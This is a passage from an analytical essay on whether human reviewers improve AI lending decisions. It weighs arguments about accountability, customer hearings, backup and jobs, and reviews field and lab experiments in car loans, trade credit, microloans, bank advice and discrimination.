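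The test also put human judgment at a disadvantage, because the recruiters saw only short applications and never spoke to a candidate, so they had no soft information. A loan adviser who has met the applicant may do better. Experienced recruiters' independence helped them improve more than novices with the 75% AI, which made errors they could find, but it limited their gains with the near-perfect AI, which made almost none.

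### Somebody to answer for the decision

One argument for having a person sign a decision is that people can then hold someone to account if it causes harm, since nobody can fine or dismiss a scoring model. A person who expects to answer for a decision may also take more care over it. The argument works when the signer is in control. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a doctor who can fairly take responsibility because her software offers recommendations but leaves her the power, information, judgment and time to decide.

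*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes what happens when the signer lacks that control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although she had little control over it, and so protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level, and other readings suggested there was too much water, so the operators shut off the emergency pumps. Part of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but the pipe whose blockage started the accident had caused trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen to keep the reactor running.

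A bank officer might sign 150 AI-drafted credit memos a day, spending about three minutes on each. If one contains an invented income figure, an inquiry may start from her signature and never reach the manager who chose the tool and set the quota. On the legal side, *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that such arrangements often fail for reasons outside the person's control, and it warns lawmakers against "scapegoating" that person.

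The best reply accepts that someone must be accountable but changes who that is. *Humans Outside the Loop*, a law review article, proposes moving liability from the person in the loop to the people outside it whose choices shape the product. The UK's senior-manager rules already do something similar for banks. Shifting liability this way could go too far, since a reviewer with nothing at stake may stop reading. A sensible division would hold the reviewer responsible for carelessness within the time she has, and make her manager responsible for how much time she gets.

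### Approval for a flawed system

Green (2021) thinks oversight rules can do harm even when nobody is unfairly blamed. He studied 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms, and claims that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. One reason he gives, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), is that overseers have many cases and tight schedules. Building on this, he argues that allowing an algorithm on condition that somebody oversees it makes a faulty tool look acceptable, while agencies and vendors pass the blame to frontline staff. This is the worst form of the stand-in role, because human oversight takes the place of fixing the tool.

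The Michigan figures suggest that reviewers sometimes help, as expected under the condition described above, so the first claim is too sweeping if it means that they never do. But the same figures support Green's second claim, since a fraud system that is wrong 44% of the time after review should not be running.

Green would require an agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public would then have to review and approve that case through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the system. He does not want agencies simply to remove the people and let the algorithm decide.

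Green's first stage applies to banks quite easily. A bank could refuse to buy a scoring system unless it performs acceptably without a reviewer, and then test whether a reviewer improves it. The second stage has no obvious counterpart in a private firm, where a board or a supervisor would have to stand in for the public. Unlike welfare agencies, banks lose money on bad loans, so they have their own reason to drop a model that approves the wrong people. They have much less reason to notice good applicants they refused, so Green's worry applies most to refusals.

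### A hearing for the customer

A rejected loan applicant may want to tell her side of the story and hear the reasons for the decision. One argument for keeping a human in the process is that people facing serious decisions are owed this, and that only another person can provide it. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong form of this argument, in which a person's presence is itself a mark of respect, from a weak form, in which the person has to do something useful, such as considering the applicant's circumstances or helping her contest the result.

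The strong form of the argument for keeping people in the process is harder to defend when a clerk can only reply that the computer won't let him do anything else. If an adviser can't override the system's red light, the applicant meets a person but has no chance of having the case reconsidered. If the adviser also doesn't know how the system reached its result, any reasons he gives are guesses made after the fact.

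People seem to care whether a person or an AI makes a decision. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate as AI played a larger part. But perceived legitimacy depended far more on whether the data had been collected for that decision or put together by a third party. If the result holds for credit, a bank that wants customers to accept its refusals might gain more by relying less on an outside agency's score than by adding a human adviser.

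These objections don't defeat the weak form, which is also cheaper because it applies only to customers who want to be heard. It would help customers whose situation doesn't fit the boxes on an online application form. A banking expert told Züger and colleagues that these forms have no free-text field, so such customers cannot describe their situation. A chatbot could now collect their explanation at any hour, but that doesn't settle whether a person should judge it. Some people would say yes even if the machine would judge more accurately, so a better chatbot is unlikely to change their minds.

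### A backup when the system fails

The argument for keeping people as a backup is that every system breaks down sometimes, and customers still get their loans if staff can take over. Züger and colleagues extend this resilience role to the yellow light, even though the system has not broken down there.

People can serve as a backup only if there are enough of them and they stay in practice. If an application takes half an hour to decide by hand, five specialists can handle 80 in an eight-hour day, which won't help a lender that receives thousands. The specialists may also have forgotten how to decide applications by hand, or never have learned how the system behaves. Crootof and colleagues point to the two Boeing 737 Max crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing at first blamed the pilots, but it had misled the aviation regulator about an automated flight-control system, and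 the pilots' training materials lacked adequate information about that system.

A bank can partly address this by giving its backup staff less to do. Five people can stop the system, handle the most urgent cases and tell everyone else to wait, if they practise. A day's delay is bearable for most consumer loans but less so for a blocked salary payment, where a second automated system may be a better backup than a room of specialists.

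### Slower and dearer credit

People are slow, which is sometimes useful. A faulty model can make thousands of wrong decisions in a few hours, whereas a person who has to approve each one limits the damage and may notice that something is wrong. Crootof and colleagues write that regulators could reduce the risks of high-frequency trading by requiring a person to approve individual trades.

Requiring a person to review every loan application hurts small borrowers most. If a review costs €10 and the bank passes the cost on, it adds one percentage point to the price of a one-year €1,000 loan but hardly matters on a €200,000 mortgage. If the review costs more than the bank's profit on a small loan, the bank may stop offering such loans. Delay can also do harm, for instance to someone who needs a car repaired to get to work on Monday.

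A bank that wants to slow an AI system down can often do so without involving a person. It can cap the number of approvals per hour, hold large transfers overnight, or stop the system when its refusal rate jumps. These controls cost little and aren't affected by fatigue. The argument for using a person to slow the process is strongest when someone has to review the delayed case anyway, such as an unusually large payment by an elderly customer who may be the victim of a scam.

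### Work that is worth keeping

The "warm body" role exists for the employee's benefit. Frank Pasquale, a legal scholar whom Crootof and colleagues discuss, makes a serious case for it. He argues that AI should complement professionals because meaningful work matters to people's self-worth and to how communities govern themselves. He adds that human decision-makers are expensive, but their pay supports the spending the economy depends on.

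In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable. They argue that firms and developers will invest too little in such AI because of misaligned incentives, path dependence (earlier choices make it hard to change course) and a widespread belief in automation. They consider remedies including tax reform and intellectual property protection for workers' expertise.

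Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish technologies that augment labour, augment capital, automate tasks, level expertise or create new tasks. Only those that create new tasks are unambiguously pro-worker, because they create demand for new expertise. Levelling expertise is less clearly so. A tool that lets a first-year adviser assess a business as well as a veteran helps the beginner but makes the veteran's experience less valuable. If the bank instead trains advisers to investigate groups of wrongly refused customers, which it previously lacked the data to do, it creates work that requires new skills.

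This argument gives almost no support to keeping an employee who presses "approve" all day. Her presence doesn't make any skill more valuable.

One argument for letting roles go is that keeping them can harm customers. Crootof and colleagues point out that protecting doctors' jobs harms patients if the protected doctors injure more of them, and that keeping human truck drivers could mean more accidents and more expensive shipping. In lending, a protected job may mean more expensive loans for people who earn less than the loan officer. Protection also favours people who already have the jobs over those who might want different ones. In *wtf is pro worker ai*, the economist Joshua Gans objects to the idea of pro-worker AI itself. He wants technology to raise welfare and make incomes more equal, but he thinks the idea is too unclear to guide what anyone should build.

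Gains to borrowers do not compensate an adviser who loses her job, and she bears the loss immediately. Her loss is a strong reason to offer retraining, redeployment or severance pay, but a weaker reason to keep people doing her old tasks. The bank has a better reason to keep people doing some of those tasks if it needs staff who can still judge a loan without AI. Employment data is needed to tell whether AI is removing such jobs.

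Crootof and colleagues also ask for honesty about the reasons for keeping people in the process, because professionals who want to keep their jobs tend to say that they are needed to catch errors, which is sometimes also true. But if accuracy is the only argument for keeping a job, that argument fails once the AI improves, as the third row of the reviewer table shows.

### Where accuracy data run out

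Once a bank has decided whose losses count, it can use data on errors to settle whether people should stay in the process to correct them. A reviewer who fixes 40 errors but creates 99 is not a safeguard, however conscientious she is. Data can settle only part of the argument about bias. A bank can measure how often it wrongly refuses applicants from different groups, but it must still judge which differences are unfair and how much accuracy to give up to reduce them.

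The arguments about backup and friction are also empirical, but they need different evidence. A bank would have to test the backup argument by running a drill with the system switched off, and the friction argument by comparing the damage a faulty model does in an hour with the harm an hour's delay does to customers.

Accuracy data can show how many errors a bank accepts by keeping a human reviewer, but not whether a customer is owed a human hearing, who deserves the blame for a bad loan, or how much a borrower should pay to preserve somebody's job. Keeping the reviewer in the third row adds 59 wrong decisions per 10,000 applications, and the bank must also pay her salary. If the bank keeps her so that customers get a hearing, it could have her see only the applicants who ask for one, which would probably eliminate most of those 59 errors.

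## Field experiments at lenders and a savings bank

Whether a reviewer improves an AI's decisions depends on how many mistakes she fixes and how many she adds. Five field experiments offer evidence on this from people doing work close to their ordinary jobs: underwriters at a US car lender, credit staff at suppliers that sell on credit, loan evaluators in microlending (two studies), and bankers at a German savings bank. The experiments don't all make the same comparison.

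| Setting | Person alone | Machine alone | Person with machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car loans | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trade credit | No | Partly: the machine's credit line was a major input | Yes, with a tool for adjusting the line |
| Microloans | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Investment advice | Only as a preliminary step | Yes | Yes |

### Car loans

In indirect car lending, the dealer sends a buyer's credit application to several lenders at once. Each lender that wants the loan offers terms, and the dealer takes whichever offer earns it the most among those the buyer will accept. At one large US lender, human underwriters used to decide which applications to bid on and at what price. Around the start of 2013, the lender introduced an automated system that could make both decisions, and began assigning each application at random to the system or to a person.

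Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) used this experiment to compare the two in *Rise of the Machines*. About 2 million applications from some 4,000 dealers led to roughly 140,000 subprime loans, made to people with weak credit records at an average interest rate of about 19%.

| | Human underwriters | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Profit as a share of the money invested | 26.4% | 29.1% |
| Loans that default | 23.5% | 21.9% |
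| Average interest rate | about 18.7% | about 19.1% |

In relative terms, the machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit and defaulted 6.8% less often. The lender also paid the dealer about half a day sooner.

Some of the extra profit came from borrowers, who paid higher rates. On an average loan of $17,800 over 69 months, the increase costs the borrower a little over $4 a month, or about $300 in total. But defaults fell, whereas raising rates alone would be expected to increase them, if anything. This suggests that the machine also matched rates to risk better.

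In an early draft, Jansen and colleagues found no difference in defaults after 12 or 18 months, but a clear one after 24. A lender that judged its experiment after a year would have concluded that people and the machine were equally good at avoiding defaults.

Much of the gap arose where the underwriters' interests differed from the lender's. For high-risk borrowers, the lender restricted loans above 125% of the car's value. Such a loan needed an exception and a higher interest rate, which made the bid less likely to win. Indarte (2021), in a discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, notes that underwriters earned about $41 per contract on average, plus quarterly pay linked to how their loans performed. An underwriter could therefore follow the guideline and still improve her chance of earning the per-contract pay by offering a risky customer a competitive rate on a loan just below the 125% threshold.

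The data fit that explanation. Loans made by human underwriters bunched just under 125%, and the borrowers there had weaker credit scores and more past bankruptcies than the underwriters' other customers near that threshold. Jansen and colleagues report that the machine's profit advantage grew from 2.7 to 7.5 percentage points at this threshold, and that its loans there were about 8 percentage points less likely to default within three years.

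The machine's advantage over people was also larger on complex loans, those whose outcomes were hard to predict from the lender's past data. On simple, low-risk loans, the two performed similarly. The machine's profit advantage was 4.1 percentage points among the quarter of borrowers with the lowest credit scores, compared with 1.9 among the quarter with the highest. These results go against the usual advice to automate easy cases and leave hard ones to people.

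Jansen and colleagues think people struggle to combine many risk factors at once. Indarte raises the possibility that complex loans are easier to manipulate, in which case the complexity result could reflect the pay problem again. She suggests checking whether the bunching under 125% was worse among complex loans. The distinction matters because a bank can change how it pays people but can do little about how many risk factors they can weigh at once.

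The underwriters also had cruder tools than the machine, which used a regression equation to estimate default risk from the borrower's characteristics. Jansen and colleagues explain that the underwriters used guidelines to sort borrowers into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate, so two borrowers at opposite ends of a tier got the same rate. Part of the machine's advantage may therefore come from using an equation instead of tiers, and the lender could have given its underwriters the equation.

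The researchers did not see the applications that either side rejected, so they could not count the good borrowers who were turned down or check directly that the two groups of applicants were alike. About two fifths of the loans were also still running, so their profit is an estimate. Using estimates looks harmless, because the machine's advantage was 2.5 percentage points among the about 19,000 loans whose full term had passed.

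The more important limit is that the design didn't have underwriters review the machine's proposals and decide whether to change them, so there were no overrides to measure. The results favour a machine over an underwriter who prices by tier and earns a fee per contract, but a bank can't infer from them whether the same underwriter would improve or worsen the machine's decisions by reviewing them.

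### A slider for trade credit

Suppliers often act as lenders by delivering goods and letting customers pay a month or two later. The suppliers in one experiment had an average of more than 7,000 customers each buying on credit. They subscribed to Credit2B, a platform that pools their payment records with other data. It uses a neural network, a model that learns patterns from many past examples, to predict whether a customer will pay late. The platform then turns the prediction into a score from 0 to 100 and a recommended credit line.

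Credit staff could not simply ignore that recommendation. Many suppliers required the platform's report in the loan file, and some required a senior manager's approval to depart from it. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with the platform to loosen this constraint for some of them. They designed a slider that started at the machine's credit line and could go up or down. Moving it also changed the report, so the loan file matched the new credit line. The instructions told staff to use the slider when they had expertise or private information about the customer.

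The researchers randomly gave the slider to about half of 428 suppliers on 30 November 2018. They compared how each group's lending changed between October 2018 and February 2019. Neither group knew it was in an experiment.

Suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the recommended credit line by 18% more than the others did. They did not lend more in total, because they offset a few large increases with many small cuts, but more of their credit went to customers with lower scores. The credit staff mostly used their discretion to back customers they thought the model had underrated.

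On average they chose well, and their customers' later payment behaviour and credit scores improved relative to those of the other suppliers' customers. But when Costello and colleagues split the customers into groups, they found that credit risk improved only among very opaque private firms, those with no public accounts and no presence on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private firms that used social media.

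A likely reason is that the model already had most of what anyone could find out about the more visible firms. A supplier knows things about a small, less visible customer that the model doesn't, because it sees the orders come in and may visit the premises. Some suppliers also wrote down what customers told them. One customer promised to pay eventually because the supplier had granted generous terms from the start. A person who knows the customer may be able to tell whether such a promise is credible, which is hard for a model.

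Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, the slider made credit risk worse. Sales orders also grew more among the suppliers that had it, so the added risk may not have been a mistake. The model predicts only late payment, while a supplier may accept some late payment to win business. Costello and colleagues could not see how suppliers paid their staff, so they could not tell whether suppliers were taking a sensible commercial risk or salespeople were chasing volume. They also did not measure whether the extra sales made up for the extra risk. A bank that judges overrides only by defaults would have the same problem, and might punish an officer for loans that made money.

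The experiment has other limits. It covered only three months with the slider, long enough to see late payments but not much of what happens to a portfolio. Suppliers without the slider could still depart from the model, and balances in the study differed from the recommended line by 62% on average, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. The platform did not record how people moved the slider. The researchers had to infer its use from the amounts customers owed, so they could not calculate a catch rate. One outcome was the customer's later credit score, which is a poor test of whether a person had information that the scoring model lacked. Costello served on the platform's advisory board, as the paper discloses.

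### Microloans and the reasons on the screen

Costello and colleagues changed how much people could do with a recommendation. Two microloan experiments changed what people could see.

*1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports a field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators approved or refused applications using either a small or a large amount of information. Some worked alone, and others had the machine's recommendation, with or without an explanation. According to *Better together*, a W. P. Carey News article from Lu's business school, the small set of information had 12 items, such as income, home ownership and the applicant's record with other microlenders. The large set added about 60 more, including online shopping, phone use, purchases of alcohol and gaming cards, and how often the applicant went to shopping centres or hospitals.

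The same article gives these default rates:

| Who decided | Information | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators, before the company introduced AI | The company's usual data | 12.8% |
| Evaluators alone | Large set | 10.6% |
| AI alone | Large set | 5.2% |
| Evaluators with the AI and its explanation | Large set | 3.1% |

The machine did much better than the evaluators, and the two together did better still. But Lu and Zhang found this further gain only when evaluators had both the large set of information and the explanation. Evaluators who had only one of these did not improve on the machine's results.

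In their account, the explanation drew evaluators' attention to a feature they would not normally have considered. Evaluators then connected it with other details in the file that the model had not taken into account, and sometimes these details corrected the model's mistake. Evaluators who saw 12 items had little to connect the feature with, and those who saw 70 items without an explanation didn't know where to start. The rethinking also narrowed a gap between men and women that came from the model's use of gaming purchases.

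This may also help explain why, in the clinicians' experiment described earlier, an easily understood explanation made people choose less accurately when the machine was wrong. The microloan evaluators had something to check the recommendation against, but an explanation can make a recommendation more convincing without providing that. This is only a guess, because the two experiments differ in many other ways.

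The improvement may still not be worth its cost to a lender. Cutting the default rate from 5.2% to 3.1% avoids 21 defaults per 1,000 loans. If an average default on these small loans cost €300, the evaluators would save the lender about €6 per loan, but they would have to study 70 items to do it. A European lender would probably also struggle to justify collecting some of those items under data protection law. The default rate is also an incomplete measure of good lending because it leaves out good applicants whom the lender refused.

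Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, looked more closely at what happens when an evaluator departs from the recommendation. The experiment again varied whether information was limited or rich and whether reasons were hidden or visible. Joint decisions were better than those made by people alone or the algorithm alone, by amounts that varied across the four combinations.

In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu says the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gains came from a fairly small number of cases. Showing evaluators the reasons changed which recommendations they disagreed with, without making them disagree much more often.

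What helped them choose was a cue that Wang and colleagues call algorithm self-contradiction. An invented case shows how it could work:

1. The system recommends refusing a shop assistant and displays the factors that counted most: a steady income, three earlier loans repaid on time, and a recent change of phone number.
2. The evaluator compares these factors with the recommendation and with each other. Two of the three are reasons to lend.
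3. She takes the mismatch as a warning and rereads the file, where she finds that the applicant moved house in the same month.
4. The move explains the new number, so she approves the loan. Had she found missed payments instead, she would have accepted the refusal.

With this cue, an evaluator only needs to notice where the algorithm's predictions are less reliable, not predict repayment better than it does in general. Evaluators in the experiment were more likely to disagree with the algorithm when they saw such a contradiction, and those disagreements were more likely to be right.

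Evaluators also departed from the recommendation because they weighed the evidence differently from the algorithm, but Wang and colleagues found that these disagreements did not improve decisions. The effect of disagreement was nonlinear, and too much of it made decisions worse. One would expect this from the break-even condition, given how accurate the algorithm was.

According to ASU News, the joint decisions reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing the number of approved borrowers who defaulted. A bank has less reason to look for wrongful refusals on its own than for any other kind of error.

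The two microloan papers share two authors and a very similar design, so they support each other less than two unrelated studies would. The cue also depends on how a system presents its reasons. When a system lists factors, the evaluator can see if they contradict each other. A language model that writes a fluent paragraph defending each recommendation might hide the contradiction, and the evaluator would lose her best signal.

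### A banker's name on the advice

Customers can ignore advice, unlike a loan decision, so even excellent advice gains a savings bank nothing if nobody follows it. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, therefore studied both how bankers changed an AI's advice and what customers did with the result. They worked with one of the largest savings banks in Germany, which was considering a new product that would let customers invest in other people's personal loans.

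The researchers trained a model on more than a million past loans from a lending platform. It correctly predicted whether a borrower would default in 73% of test cases. In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten loans, once before and once after seeing the AI's risk rating. They had the same seven facts as the AI, such as the loan amount and the borrower's income and occupation. The researchers showed them the rating but not the AI's recommendation on whether to invest, so that they would have to think about the rating. The bankers made the final decision and could earn €10 for each of two randomly chosen recommendations that proved correct.

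The bankers' final recommendations agreed with the AI's 70% of the time and were about 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's alone. Yang and colleagues conclude that the bankers did not compromise quality, because a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). With only 27 bankers, however, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about eight points to a gain of about two, so it is safer to say that the bankers did no great harm.

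The same figures allow a rough estimate of how often the bankers were right to depart from the AI. Each recommendation was either to invest or not, so every departure either corrected a mistake or created one. If bankers departed from the AI in 30 cases out of 100 and ended up with 3 fewer correct recommendations, they made 13 or 14 corrections and 16 or 17 new mistakes, so slightly fewer than half of their changes were right.

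In October and November, research assistants recruited customers who were visiting two of the bank's branches. Each customer had a €100 stake for each of ten loans, and decided whether to invest before and after receiving advice. At least one participant in ten would receive the real result of one decision. The researchers randomly divided the 130 customers in the final analysis into three groups:

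| Group | Customers | Advice they received | How the researchers described its source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-only | 45 | The AI's | An AI |
| Human-AI | 42 | The bankers', made with the AI | A banker who worked with an AI |
| "Human-only" | 43 | The same as in the Human-AI group | A banker, with no mention of AI |

For four of the ten loans, the AI and the bankers gave the same advice. Customers followed it 79% of the time when they thought a banker had been involved and 68% of the time when they thought it came from an AI alone. Across all ten loans, the banker's involvement raised the share of advice that customers followed by 15.5 percentage points, after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers.

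The "Human-only" group helps to explain this, because its results show that a banker's presence was enough. If customers had believed that a banker and an AI together give better advice than a banker alone, those in the Human-AI group should have followed the advice more than those in the Human-only group. They followed it slightly less.

That result might simply reflect customers' belief that bankers judge loans better than an AI does. Yang and colleagues tested this explanation online in 2024, with 87 German-speaking participants in the final analysis. Both groups received the same advice and learned that it was right about 70% of the time. People still followed it somewhat more often when a banker had taken part, 71% of the time against 65%. Their prior beliefs about the accuracy of bankers and AI did not account for the difference.

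The paper attributes the effect to emotional trust, the feeling of being comfortable relying on an adviser, as distinct from judging the adviser competent. It draws on a theory of persuasion that separates the content of a message from cues around it, such as who delivers it. People are thought to rely more on those cues when they are unsure. In the branches, the banker's involvement raised the rate by 21 points for the riskier loans and 9 for the safer ones, though the smaller increase could be due to chance.

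The emotional explanation is plausible but not settled. Answers to the questions meant to measure trust in the adviser's competence were not very consistent with one another, and the researchers had to drop one question. A poor measure can easily miss a real effect, so competence may matter more than the results suggest. The descriptions in the branch experiment also differed in more than the source. For instance, customers in the two groups that heard about the AI learned its accuracy, while the "Human-only" group heard about the banker's experience and financial interest in good results.

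Customers who followed the advice more also earned more. Yang and colleagues estimate the increase in final payoffs at about 45%, using a logarithmic measure that heavily weights loans on which customers lost most of their money. An increase is easy to believe, because seven of the ten recommendations were right in each group.

### When the advice is bad

The other three recommendations were wrong, and emotional trust would not make customers follow only the good ones. If the gap between 79% and 68% also holds for wrong advice, a banker's involvement leads 11 more customers in every 100 to take it. Yang and colleagues similarly warn that where the AI is unreliable, customers may rely too much on advice they would otherwise have sensibly discounted.

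Suppose the bank updates its model and the share of right recommendations falls from 70% to 45%. The same banker presents the advice, and customers feel as comfortable as before. If she has no information beyond the AI's and changes its recommendations no better than the 27 bankers did, she won't correct the advice and will mainly help to sell it. Customers averse to algorithms would do better in this case, although the same aversion cost them money when the advice was good.

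The effect is also easy to exploit. Customers never saw how much a banker had changed, so an employee who approves every recommendation unread would probably earn the bank the same trust. That employee would fill the stand-in role from Crootof and colleagues' list, and would also increase sales. The bankers in the experiment made money only from accurate recommendations, so a bank that earns a commission would be more tempted to do this.

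A supervisor could ask the bank how often its advisers change the AI's advice and how many of those changes turn out to be right. If advisers rarely change it, the bank has little basis for presenting the advice as a banker's work. The experiment did not test whether customers would trust the advice less if they knew this, and those who are reassured by a human adviser may not care much about how often the adviser changes the advice.

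### Why the results differ

People improved some of the machine's decisions in trade credit and, under the right conditions, in microlending. They made no clear difference at the savings bank. At the car lender, they did worse than a machine whose decisions they had no chance to review. Three differences between the settings probably explain much of this variation.

People can add the most when they know something the AI doesn't. Suppliers deal with their customers every month, whereas car underwriters work from an application and an occasional word from the dealer, and the savings bankers had only the same seven facts as the AI. Indarte therefore doubts that the car-loan result would carry over to small-business lending, where soft information matters more. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines that kind of lending, using records from a company whose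 officers decide after receiving an AI's recommendation.

Soft information also takes effort to collect. Liu (2022) found in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* that loan officers can use only a few of the hard data points that a machine-learning model identifies as useful. But they treat striking data points, such as a sudden jump in cash flow, as red flags that show them where to ask for more information. Officers who have only the file and can't phone the borrower can do little to resolve these red flags.

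Private information can't be the whole explanation, however, because the microloan evaluators had none and still improved on the machine. They had the reasons for its recommendation and a detailed file to compare them with. The savings bankers had only a risk rating and seven facts, which gave them much less chance to find a contradiction. Car underwriters had a table of tiers. The information on the screen is also the easiest of these factors for a bank to change, and it seems to explain why some evaluators added nothing while others cut defaults by two fifths.

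Pay affects how people use what they know. A car underwriter who earned a fee per contract had a reason to get a risky borrower under the 125% line, and better information about that borrower might only have helped her do it. A supplier's salesperson may have had a similar reason to be generous to a customer whom rivals were courting. The savings bankers were paid for being right. They did little harm to the advice, but few banks pay their advisers that way, and bankers in a branch with sales targets may do more.

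None of the five experiments randomly varied pay, so its effect has to be inferred from settings that also differ in country, product and year. The bunching under 125% is the strongest evidence that pay matters, because it appears exactly where the lender's rule made bunching profitable. A bank with a few dozen loan officers could test this directly by paying half of them per file and the other half for how their loans perform. The test could take years, because the car lender's defaults took two years to diverge.

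## Controlled experiments with simulated lending decisions

Researchers who simulate lending decisions can do things that the field experiments did not. They can pay some participants based on whether loans are repaid and others a flat fee, and they can find out beforehand how every applicant would behave, including those who are refused. They can also give participants an AI that discriminates, which would be unethical for a bank to try on its customers. But participants usually risk very little money and never meet the borrower.

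### Bankers choosing between two strangers

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether human oversight stops an AI from discriminating. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources (HR).

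The researchers recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each said how much they would return if a banker lent them 100 points, worth €4.30, and the money tripled to 300. They could keep all of it, but on average they chose to return 108. They also did sums for five minutes so that the HR staff could hire them for their arithmetic.

The researchers then trained AI models to predict how applicants would perform. The version they called "fair" used age, education, income and an "interview" score for motivation and self-confidence. The version they called "generic" also used gender and nationality, and it gave men much better grades than women and Germans somewhat better grades than Italians. "Fair" means only that the model lacked those two inputs, and income can still partly indicate gender. The team had tried a standard method for correcting bias, but could not get it to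 protect both gender and nationality at once.

Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. A third worked without AI, a third with the fair AI and a third with the generic AI. The AI displayed plus and minus signs for each characteristic and an overall grade. The instructions warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and assured users of the fair AI that relying on it would not. Everyone's pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had behaved.

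Most participants made little use of the AI. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two levels higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. They also rated the two as equally fair, although the instructions had told them which one they had.

The bankers' results show what this cost them:

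| Group | Points returned by chosen applicants | Points if bankers had followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 109 | – |
| Fair AI | 107 | 115 |
| Generic AI | 110 | 120 |

Without AI, the bankers did no better than if they had picked applicants at random, and neither AI improved their results. Following the generic AI would have earned them 10 more points, or about 43 cents.

Those last figures probably overstate the AI's performance, because the researchers had the models grade the same 528 applicants they had learned from. The reported accuracy of 92% for the generic lending model is hard to believe for a prediction of strangers' generosity from six facts about them. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much money the bankers gave up, but better evidence of how people respond to an AI's grades, because that does not depend on the grades being right.

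### The AI's grades and people's own preferences

Without AI, participants overall favoured women and Germans. The bankers, when analysed separately, showed no bias by gender or nationality and gave more weight to income, so the preference for women came from the HR staff.

The generic AI moved choices towards men and Germans, even though people followed it so little. A small influence can change the overall result if it always goes in the same direction. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, reports that the advantage for women turned into discrimination against them. In the longer report, this reversal is clearest among male participants. Italian participants showed no bias against other Italians when they worked alone, but they did when they used the generic AI.

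The fair AI removed the preference for women but did not change the German participants' bias against Italians. A person can still take nationality into account when the AI gives no grade for it.

Before choosing, participants stated which types of applicant they preferred and how much each characteristic mattered to them. Those who stated a stronger preference for women or Italians chose them more often, and this link was about equally strong whether participants used either of the AIs or none. The AI's grades and participants' own preferences therefore affected the choice separately, and the two effects could add up, for instance when someone who already preferred men used an AI that graded men higher.

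The economist T. A. Khan has argued that even an unbiased AI could help a prejudiced person discriminate more precisely. Suppose a manager hires a woman only if she seems at least two points better than the man she is competing with. If her work would be of quality 7 and his of quality 6, a perfect AI shows the manager a one-point gap, and he always hires the man. Without the AI, he may misjudge them as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. Khan's argument gave Gaudeul and colleagues a reason to check for this effect. They found no sign of it, but their test was weak because people barely used the accurate grades they were given.

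These professionals could override any recommendation, a power that Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to secure, and they had been clearly warned about the generic AI. They overrode recommendations often, but they did not target the discrimination, and their pay gave them no incentive to do so. In interviews afterwards, 13 of them tended to put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

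The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which announced the study, calls for continuous monitoring of AI-assisted outcomes. For a bank, this means comparing approval rates between groups both before and after human review. A bank that tested the fair AI in this experiment, but not the final decisions, would have missed the bias that German participants added.

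Several features of the experiment limit what a bank can conclude from it. Bankers received only €4.40 on average for their choices, so they had very little to lose by choosing carelessly. Repayment was voluntary rather than required by a contract, and the bankers saw no credit history. Participants were also warned that the system might discriminate, which few employers tell their staff about a new system. That warning, together with the questions about gender and nationality just before the task, may have made participants warier than they would be at work, so staff who aren't warned might follow a biased system more closely.

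### Explanations people prefer to avoid

The Joint Research Centre showed explanations to every participant who had AI assistance. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied whether people want to see them. His participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender that offered each approved borrower an interest-free loan of $10,000. Rand (2026) reports in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* that Chan recruited 2,512 people online and showed them pairs of unemployed borrowers who needed money for living expenses. The AI estimated one borrower's risk of default at below 10% and the other's at above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and fund both.

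The loans were real, but each participant had only a small chance of deciding one. *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, Chan's (2025) registration of his design, explains that a participant's answers would determine the lender's decision if they were randomly selected.

Participants were more likely to override the AI when an explanation revealed that it had penalised a borrower for being non-White or female. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, reports an increase of 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6% in relative terms. Those figures imply that the override rate rose from about 18% to about 26%, so roughly three quarters of participants still accepted the recommendation after learning that race and gender had contributed to it.

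Whether such an override is good depends on what counts as an error. If the bank cares only about repayment, funding a borrower with a 90% risk of default changes a right decision to a wrong one and raises the false override rate. If the bank considers it wrong to penalise someone for her race, the same decision raises the catch rate. A bank has to choose a definition of error before it can calculate either rate.

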